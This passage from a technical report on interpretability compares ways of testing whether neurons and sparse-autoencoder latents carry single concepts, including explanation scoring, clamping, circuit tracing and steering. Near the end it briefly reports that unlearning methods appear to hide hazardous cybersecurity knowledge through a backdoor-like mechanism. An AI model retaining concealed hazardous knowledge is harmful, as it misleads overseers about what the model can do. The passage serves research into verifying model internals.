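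Researchers also disagree about what the score should reward. A unit with activations near 10 for nouns, 20 for verbs, 30 for adjectives and 40 for adverbs would score 1 too. Fereidouni and colleagues think such a unit may still count as monosemantic, because the part of speech can be read from its value. This report calls it polysemantic, because it doesn't stand for one concept over its whole range. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, deliberately ignore the strength of activations for a similar reason.

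Klotz and colleagues studied SAEs for image models and matched latents to attributes that people had labelled, such as a bird's striped belly. A larger SAE has more latents, so its best match tends to be better even by chance. They corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They then made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. Larger SAEs matched the labels better, but their latents tended to respond less reliably to the changes. Some matches presumably depended on things that merely accompany the attribute, such as the background.

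### Concepts that nobody labelled

These tests can detect only concepts that somebody thought to label. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked four case studies that were easy to analyse, and that a latent for text about fantasy games would have been much harder to test. Nobody would have labelled base64 that decodes to ordinary text before finding the latent for it.

If a unit has a second meaning that the labels don't cover, its responses to that meaning are counted as mistakes. Reading the mistakes can therefore reveal the second meaning, although a random sample can miss a rare one, as with Foote's GPT-2 neuron. If the location unit also responds to chess moves but the million tokens contain no chess, even reading every mistake won't reveal this. Gurnee and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to prove that even their French neuron is monosemantic, because someone would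 have to decide what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for rare exceptions. They suggest looking at the neuron's strongest activations in collections that should contain hardly any French.

Synthetic data avoids the problem of missing labels because every feature is known in advance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 features and measures each latent's specificity and sensitivity for the feature it matches best. The results apply to language models only if real features resemble the synthetic ones.

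A failed search for a matching unit is also hard to interpret. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when one latent can pick out exactly that set. A latent with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If a concept's examples are surrounded by other examples, no flat boundary can separate them, though several latents together may. A model could therefore represent places well even if no single latent passes the test for "place".

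## Scoring descriptions: human raters and language models as judges

Researchers can also test a unit without labelled text. They look at some of its activations, write a short description of what it seems to respond to, and test the description on new examples. If the unit has one meaning, someone who has never seen its activations should be able to predict them from the description. Given "the names of rivers", for example, they would predict that the unit is active on "Danube" and inactive on "teapot". The description has to be short because a long enough list could predict any unit's activations.

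### A blinded comparison of latents and neurons

Bricken and colleagues used human judgement to compare their latents with the neurons of the same small model. They divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, not just the strongest. One team member, Adam Jermyn, rated 412 of these intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which.

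Jermyn formed one interpretation of each unit from its activations and the tokens it promotes, and scored each interval out of 14. An interval could earn up to 5 points for how well its active tokens fitted the interpretation, and up to 3 each for Jermyn's confidence, how specific the interpretation was, and how well the promoted tokens fitted it. The median interval from a latent scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it.

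The gap is very large, but it rests on one rater with a stake in the result. The blinding may also have been imperfect. On random text, the latents were inactive on about 88% of tokens and the neurons on only 54%, so a unit that responded to much of the text was probably a neuron. The team also excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents, which were active on almost no text or none. Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones, so even the latents were not equally clear over their whole range.

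A second test used the units' effects on the output, which SAE training does not use. Claude wrote a description of each unit and then judged, for 100 tokens it had not seen, whether each would plausibly come next when the unit was active. Half were tokens the unit strongly promotes and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. However, Claude had seen the ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the description, so the test partly measures whether the next fifty promoted tokens resemble those ten, rather than whether a unit's inputs alone predict its outputs.

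### Can people predict a vision unit's response?

When predictions from a description fail, the unit may lack a single meaning, or the description may be bad. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided this ambiguity by not using descriptions. They showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that hardly activate it, and asked which of two new images would activate it more.

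The team collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models. When the reference images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Artificial images from feature visualisation helped less than photographs for every model.

Larger models and training sets did not usefully improve the results. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. The newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. The lack of improvement counts slightly against the superposition account, since a larger network has more units and could give more features their own unit. But a larger network may also represent more features, in which case its features would share units as much as before.

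The 80% accuracy applies to the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images come from the extremes of the whole collection. When the team took them from around the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation, accuracy fell sharply, and with artificial reference images it fell nearly to chance. Units that were easy to predict in the easiest version were not reliably easy to predict in the harder ones.

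A polysemantic unit can also pass this test. If its nine reference images show cats and cars, a rater can still tell that a new picture of a car fits better than one of a teapot. So the results are good evidence that strong activations follow a visible pattern, but they don't establish that the pattern is a single concept.

### Explain, simulate, correlate

Human judgement is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore gave both halves of the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model. For each neuron, the procedure has three steps:

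1. **Explain.** Collect the excerpts that activate the neuron most. Show GPT-4 the tokens with their activations and ask for a short description.
2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts, but no activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on every token.
3. **Correlate.** Compare the predictions with the real activations.

If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ the simulated one, and a bar marks an average, the score is the Pearson correlation:

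$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are unrelated. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that the team had a better measure, but it needed more computation. It involved running GPT-2 with the simulated activations in place of the real ones and seeing how much its output changed. The team used the correlation because it followed this measure reasonably well, and also confirmed that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

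Most neurons scored poorly; the average in layer 10, for instance, was 0.147. In its summary of the research, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but described most of these as not very interesting. Scores also fell as the team moved to larger models. A low score could mean that a neuron is polysemantic, but it could also come from a poor description, since GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, or from a simulator misapplying a good one.

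The team also searched for directions in layer 10 that GPT-4 could describe well, and reached an average score of 0.718. Because they adjusted the directions to raise that score, the result shows that describable directions exist, but not that the model uses them.

### When the test text is too easy

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may not activate a given neuron at all. Bills and colleagues therefore mixed random excerpts with ones that strongly activate the neuron. This makes scoring practical, but it can also let a vague description get a perfect score.

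Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on the name of any river and 0 on everything else. Three people describe it as responding to "rivers", "places" and "the Danube", and a simulator follows each description exactly. One river name in five is the Danube. In a million tokens of ordinary text there are 500 river names and 9,500 names of other places. The scores depend heavily on the test text:

| Test text | "Rivers" | "Places" | "The Danube" |
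|---|---|---|---|
| 5 river names and 5 random words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus 5 names of other places | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| A million tokens of ordinary text | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

On the easy text, the description "places" gets a perfect score because every place in the test is a river. On ordinary text, it scores lower than "the Danube", which misses four fifths of the rivers. Easy text can therefore reverse the order of two imperfect descriptions as well as inflate scores.

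EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives a more realistic example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A simulator could predict that the latent is active on "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a description. It checked whether each score fell when the concept was made much too narrow, by deleting half of its labels at random, or much too broad, by adding extra ones. Only five measures passed both tests, among them F1, intersection over union and correlation, though correlation failed when it was computed on a mixture of top-activating and random examples.

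Showing people only the strongest examples also failed. For a neuron that responds to pets, every top image shows an animal, so "animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet". Such a study measures specificity but not sensitivity, as the earlier sections define them.

Bricken and colleagues found that scores for real latents depend heavily on the choice of text. They first scored Claude's descriptions on examples from the whole activation range, and latents did clearly better than neurons. When they reweighted the examples to match ordinary text, many latents' scores dropped almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. A typical latent is active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so even a few false alarms outweigh all the correct predictions. The team thought this weighting rewarded overly narrow descriptions, which is a reasonable complaint, but anyone who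 uses a description to monitor ordinary text will face the same false alarms.

### Detection and intruder tests

Predicting a number for every token is slow, and many uses of a description don't need it. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and whole excerpts, then decides which excerpts activate the unit. In a variant called fuzzing, the model sees excerpts with particular tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. The instructions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) include an example for a latent about American football positions, especially the tight end. Marks on "tight end" are correct, while marks on "about" and "men" in a sentence about line coaches are wrong, although the sentence is about football.

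Detection has the same weakness as simulation if the inactive excerpts are random. For a feature that responds to rivers, the description "places" would score almost as well as "rivers", unless somebody deliberately included inactive excerpts about cities.

In an intruder test, which doesn't require a description of the unit, a person or a language model sees, say, four excerpts that activate the unit and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If all four activating excerpts mention rivers, the intruder is easy to find. If only three do and the fourth is about chess, the judge has to guess between the chess excerpt and the intruder.

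A unit with two meanings can still score well. Suppose half of its activations concern rivers and half concern chess. Half the time, four random excerpts will include three on one subject and one on the other, and the judge must guess between that one and the intruder. In the other cases, the four are all on one subject or split evenly, so only the intruder stands alone. A perfect judge would therefore be right 75% of the time. A rarer second meaning would often not appear among the four excerpts.

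All these scores also depend on details unrelated to the unit. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while changing the text collection, the random choice of excerpts, the model that wrote the descriptions and the descriptions' wording. Together, these choices caused more variation in the scores than the design of the SAE did. For simulation scores on the smaller of two language models, the choice of excerpts accounted for 59% of the variance and SAE design for less than 7%.

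Detection was the most stable method, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. But even with detection, the ten highest-scoring latents from one random draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring from another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores varied much less between draws, so comparisons of averages, like the one between latents and neurons, are more reliable than any claim that a particular latent is monosemantic because it scored 0.9.

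### Huang and colleagues' criticism

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether the best of GPT-4's descriptions were right in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from the roughly 0.6% whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they wrote sentences containing things that fit the description and searched a large collection of text for other things that activated it.

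The neurons were active on 64% of the items that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the items that activated them fitted the descriptions. The paper treats the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so it calls these figures precision and recall, but here they correspond to sensitivity and specificity. The average F1 was 0.56. One neuron for "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

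Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions can score so well. A neuron might respond only to "2000" but have the description "years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five top-activating excerpts and five random ones, so the mistake affects it only if "2001" occurs in one of the random five.

They also objected to the language of the descriptions. More than 30% of the descriptions in the full set contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. A vague description is harder to refute, and someone who wants to use it to edit or monitor a model can't go back to GPT-4 to clarify it.

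Their last test was causal. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should output 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, then replacing their activations with those from the same sentence about 2000 should change the output to 2001. The team made similar swaps for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations matched the concept in the test sentences had a much larger effect.

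This is strong evidence against relying on the descriptions, but weaker evidence against the neurons. The matching neurons did affect the answers, so the descriptions had pointed to the wrong ones. No single neuron was enough to change an answer, but that is unsurprising if a fact usually depends on many neurons with related meanings, as Shone and Dunlap later found. The F1 test is also strict because it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI had claimed only that a score of 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity, and had warned that high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar text.

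### Better tests and better descriptions

Descriptions can be scored on all inputs, but this is difficult with human raters when the concept is rare. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of about 13% among online workers. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard, a worker would correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

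The team concentrated on the images that most affected the correlation, corrected statistically for the uneven sample, and combined several ratings of each image using Bayes' theorem. This cut the cost of their study about 150-fold, from $108,000 to $720. The best descriptions of vision neurons were weighted lists, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which scored higher than recent descriptions by language models. We would expect this if many of these neurons respond to several things, but a weighted list is also more flexible and might fit a single fuzzy concept better too.

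In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating positive and negative activations separately. One neuron activates negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest and positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each case and kept the one with the best simulation score. Scores can vary widely between candidates. For one last-layer neuron, an early set of five included "mentions of stability, reliability", which scored 0.08, and one about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

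The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people, but this doesn't show that the automatic ones are better. Choi and colleagues selected the automatic descriptions for their simulation scores and trained the simulator on machine-written descriptions, which may have put human phrasing at a disadvantage. The scores also came from 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones, the kind of test that Huang and colleagues had criticised. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons that matter for a particular behaviour are sometimes active at lower levels, which their descriptions might not cover.

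Liu and colleagues instead give each neuron several descriptions. Their method, *NeuronScope*, prompts a language model to list everything that a neuron's top examples might have in common. It splits the answer into separate conditions, groups those with similar wording, and rewrites one description per group over up to five rounds, keeping whichever version best predicts the neuron's activations. It produced about five descriptions per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and just over two in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting raised scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.1. The numerical comparison is with the same method without rewriting, so it doesn't measure how much the extra descriptions helped.

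A neuron with five descriptions does not necessarily have five meanings. *NeuronScope* studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may be unusually broad, and its method groups statements about a neuron rather than the neuron's activations. For one Llama neuron, an earlier kind of description listed Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla, Stillwater and other American towns, often near the name of a university. *NeuronScope* replaced it with three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These are three guesses about how broad one concept is, and "college towns" might have been a better description.

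The method can also lose a meaning. The first draft for another neuron included words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the neuron's six final descriptions mentions calculation.

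## Switching units off and on: does the model use the concept?

A description can predict a unit's activations perfectly without showing whether the model uses them. For example, a neuron could be active on every river name while its output vector hardly changes any logit and points in a direction that no later layer uses. It would pass any test based only on when it is active, yet removing it would barely change what the model writes about rivers.

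Researchers test whether a unit affects a model's output by changing the unit's activation while the model runs. For example, removing the Arabic-script latent made Bricken and colleagues' model worse at predicting Arabic text.

### Ablation, clamping, swapping and direct effects

Ablation means setting a unit's activation to zero or to a neutral value such as its average. Clamping means holding the activation at a chosen value, often several times its maximum on ordinary text. In a swap, the researcher turns down the units for one concept, turns up the units for another, and checks whether the output changes to match.

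Researchers can also calculate a unit's direct effect on the logits without changing anything. If a neuron has activation $a$ and output vector $\mathbf{w}$, and $U$ is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits, then

$$\Delta\,\text{logits} \approx a\,U\mathbf{w}$$

This leaves out a rescaling step just before the logits and, more importantly, everything that later layers do with the neuron's output.

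An invented example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", whose logit is 4.5 higher than "Lyon"'s. Five neurons each contribute 1 to this lead, and we assume that contributions are additive.

| What the researcher changes | Lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | Paris |
| One neuron set to zero | 3.5 | Paris |
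| All five neurons set to zero | −0.5 | Lyon |
| One neuron held at −5 times its usual activation | −1.5 | Lyon |

Ablating any one of the five neurons changes the logits but never the answer, so a researcher who checks only the answer could miss that each neuron matters. Clamping can make a neuron seem more important than it is, because holding it at an extreme value changes the answer even though it normally contributes no more than the other four.

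In real networks, units' contributions don't simply add up. Later layers may partly make up for a missing unit, and zero can be a strange value for a unit that is rarely near it. A swap test is harder to pass by accident, because almost any serious damage can make a model give a wrong answer but would rarely produce the particular one the researcher predicted.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known clamping experiment is from Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, one of which responds most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

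The team gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language they show, this latent had the highest average activation. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Some latents respond to many pictures regardless of content, so the team excluded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge latent was the most active of the rest.

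The Golden Gate Bridge latent also activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and on similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 examples from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted the description, and the examples with strong activations all fitted well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge when this latent is active, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. The objection seems fair if someone uses the latent as a detector without setting a threshold.

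The latent is also only one of several that represent the bridge. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the next most active latents were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks.

Templeton and colleagues then clamped the latent to ten times its maximum activation. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude normally answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was an AI model and had none. With the latent clamped, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and it mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any question. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy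 day.

This result supports the interpretation because the team had based it only on the inputs that activate the latent, and then clamped the latent on prompts where it would normally be inactive. If the interpretation had been badly wrong, Claude would probably have kept bringing up something else, or produced nonsense.

But no ordinary text activates the latent at ten times its maximum. The experiment shows that later layers treat a very strong push in this direction as being about the bridge, but not how much the latent contributes when somebody mentions the bridge in passing, or what its weak activations do. The effect may differ at other strengths, as it did for Hewitt's steering vector, which produced different behaviours at different lengths.

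Extreme clamping can also produce behaviour that reveals little about how a model normally acts. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They caution that this doesn't mean the model would write such things in normal use. Anthropic concluded more broadly that such latents are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world, but clamping alone can't justify that conclusion.

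### Bugs in code and addition

Some other latents in the study passed more demanding tests. One responded to a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero and functions that received invalid input, so the team interpreted it as a latent for errors in code.

When the researchers clamped the feature to three times its maximum activation, the model predicted an error message for a bug-free program. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum, the model was given a program with a real bug and predicted the result the program would have produced without it.

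Both of these results could occur if the latent merely made error messages more or less likely, but a third result is harder to explain that way. When the prompt ended where a programmer would type a new line, clamping the latent to a negative value made the model rewrite the function with the spelling corrected. The team acknowledge that this depended on the details of the prompt.

Another latent was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that did so only by calling another function that adds. The team asked the model to run a function that multiplies two numbers, with 1 and 2 as inputs, and it correctly answered 2. When the team clamped the latent to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum.

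Under normal conditions, when the model ran a function that really did add, this latent was among the ten with the largest estimated effects on the answer. That removes much of the worry about extreme values, at least for this latent.

### Strongly active units and important ones

The estimates come from a method called attribution. Ablating every active latent requires running the model once for each, so researchers often use the gradient to approximate the result. For a prompt whose answer is Sacramento, with Albany as the alternative, the attribution of latent $i$ is

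$$A_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\big(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}}-\ell_{\text{Albany}}\big)$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, and $\ell$ is a logit. The gradient gives the rate at which Sacramento's lead changes as the activation vector moves, so $A_i$ estimates how much the lead would shrink if the latent were switched off. In the team's case studies, attributions correlated with actual ablation effects at 0.8.

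The prompt was about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would take. But the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, the California latent 97th and the Los Angeles latent 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

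Templeton and colleagues then changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The latents for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. This makes it less likely that the California latent had only been adding a general association with west coast basketball. However, they call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the same method found mostly latents for the wording of the input or for the next word, with no interesting intermediate steps.

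In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that how selectively a unit in an image network responded to one class was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it. Similarly, in the sparse-probing study, removing the French neuron from the largest language model barely affected its predictions of French. A monosemantic unit can therefore be unimportant, either because other units do the same job or because its concept rarely matters. Researchers who choose units by how clean they look may end up studying unimportant ones.

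### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used swaps in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to investigate how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might only have learned to associate the combination of "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

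The team traced the answer with a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. The method replaces the model's MLP neurons with a second network of more interpretable latents, 30 million in this case. These latents are like an SAE's, except that they approximate what the neurons compute instead of only rewriting their activations. The researchers calculate how the latents affect one another on a particular prompt, group those with related meanings by hand, and graph the main connections.

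The graph contained the two-step route. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activated latents that make the model say a capital. Both activated groups then promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations were partly right.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, the team had to check it on the original model. They clamped one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas group made the Texas group less active but hardly changed the group for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

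For the swap, the team ran a similar prompt about Oakland and found the latents for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group. The model answered "Sacramento".

Arbitrary damage would be unlikely to produce that city. The California latents also had the expected effect in a sentence about Dallas, which shows that they don't depend on the original mention of Oakland. When the replacement was not a US state, some swaps needed stronger activation to change the answer. The team suggest that such concepts may fit less naturally into the computation already under way.

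The team named and grouped the latents before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the names to fit the results. But they swapped whole groups, so the experiment is good evidence that the group represents Texas and weaker evidence that any latent in it has a single meaning. Three polysemantic neurons can together pick out "social security" almost perfectly, and a group of latents could work the same way.

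Some of the measured effects were also bound to agree with the graph, because the method holds earlier layers at their altered values, which automatically produces certain changes inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the model's answers. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples come from these successes.

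One of those examples addresses the concern that an intervention may work only because it is too strong. While writing a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit", the model activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break before the second line. The team suppressed these latents and activated one for "green", repeating the experiment at each position in the text. The intervention affected the final word only when applied at the line break. If it had been strong enough to force "green" into any sentence, it should have worked at other positions too.

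The Dallas result doesn't seem to depend on one company's model or on learned latents. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by tracing the computation through the model's own neurons. In both cases, people interpreted the graphs by hand, which leaves some room for finding the steps they expected.

### Latents for names the model knows

A unit can also represent something about the model itself. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found latents that indicate whether a language model recognises a named entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. Researchers can't label examples of this concept from text alone and have to question the model, because one model may know a film that another doesn't.

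Changing these latents could make the model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent details about ones it didn't. They worked partly by disrupting the attention heads (parts of an attention block that move information between positions) that normally carry an entity's attributes to the final token.

The SAEs were trained on the base model, as it was before chat training, but their latents still affected when the chat version refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training used an existing mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues report signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku also has circuits that track the extent of its knowledge, so such mechanisms may be fairly common.

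It is less clear that the concept is "known to the model". A latent for famous names would be active on much the same people and films. The experiments show that the latents affect refusals, but a fame latent might too, since a model could reasonably use fame as a guide to whether to answer. Testing famous names that the model knows little about would distinguish the two interpretations.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

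Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 study applied this kind of evidence to neurons. A neuron that responds to a confusing mixture of texts might still have a simple effect if its output vector has a readable meaning.

To include the effects of later layers, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). To build it, researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes the residual stream at the end of the model. They average the result over many positions in many texts:

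$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final}}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{readout of } \mathbf{w} = U J_\ell\,\mathbf{w}$$

The readout lists tokens, each with a score for how much the neuron's output vector tends to promote it. If later layers did nothing, $J_\ell$ would leave $\mathbf{w}$ unchanged and the readout would match the direct effect.

Because the J-lens is an average, it can miss a vector whose effect depends on context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions also contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each, and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters.

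The neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author is in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its vector lowers the logit of "John", but its substantial activations are all negative, so they raise the logit instead. For example, if the vector changed the logit by −0.5 and the activation were −3, the neuron would raise the logit by 1.5, making "John" about 4.5 times as likely relative to tokens that the neuron doesn't affect.

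This neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, but it doesn't count towards the 1% or fewer of sampled cases in which Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once. That figure also depends on which concepts count as unrelated. The J-lens describes everything in tokens, so it may miss a second contribution that no token expresses well.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether a neuron's vector means the same thing in different parts of the model. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. This removes the objection to studying neurons that each layer might use its own code.

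Whether the "John" neuron is monosemantic depends on cases that those two examples don't cover. If it represents the concept "the next word is John", it should also be active just before the name in passages about John Lennon or the king who agreed to Magna Carta, and inactive when the next word is Luke or the name of another password cracker. If it passes these tests, it represents one concept, though the concept is a word and not a person. If it is active only for the Ripper and the Gospel, it still responds to two things, and "John" only explains why they can share a neuron without causing trouble.

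Lindsey and colleagues name latents to distinguish subjects from words the model is about to produce. "Texas" represents a subject, and "say Austin" represents an upcoming word. Interpreting the "John" neuron as "say John" gives a clear prediction, whereas "John" alone could mean the subject or the word.

### When units are poor controls

One way to steer a model is to turn up a latent that seems to represent the desired concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. For example, a model can be prompted to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and the rest of its answer will probably make more sense than Golden Gate Claude's.

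This was strong evidence against the idea that SAEs were already practical tools, but weaker evidence about whether their latents have single meanings. A latent may respond only to discussions of grief and still be poor at making the model produce them, because the model uses it to interpret the input and not to choose the next word. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour, which researchers ignore when they choose latents by what activates them.

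*Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds directly to the AxBench result, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It applied AxBench's ratings to Gemma 2 9B, using labelled material from several Stack Exchange forums. The earlier result, in which SAEs did worse than the baselines, may therefore not apply to every way of using an SAE. Even in this paper, the strength of some interventions had to be chosen to make their effect visible, and that effect did not necessarily match the latent's label.

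Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, although nobody had trained the vectors for steering. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using the examples that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and their J-lens readouts. Including the readouts may have helped, because they show what a neuron adds and not only what activates it.

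In the same study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, by a mechanism resembling a backdoor. Likewise, a model that stops giving an answer after an ablation may still contain the information in units that nobody has switched off.

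## Controls and repeats: do the features belong to the model or to the method?

Most of the latents described so far come from one SAE training run on one trained model. They could be interpretable for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned, because text is itself highly structured. The word "file", for example, recurs often, and even an untrained network turns it into the same starting vector each time. An SAE trained on that network's activations could easily give "file" its own latent.

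Researchers use controls and repeats to check whether features belong to the model or to the method. In a control, they replace something learned with something random and see whether the latents look just as good. In a repeat, they retrain the SAE or the model from a different random start and see whether the same units appear again.

### Models that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but destroys the arrangement training produced. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical typesetting, and the team couldn't find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than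 the text alone would.

A larger test was less reassuring. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They used fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, to score descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only when the team replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

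It may seem odd that a random network produces latents that anyone can describe. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by an amount $z_i$. If we ignore the activation function, a random layer multiplies this vector by a random matrix $W$:

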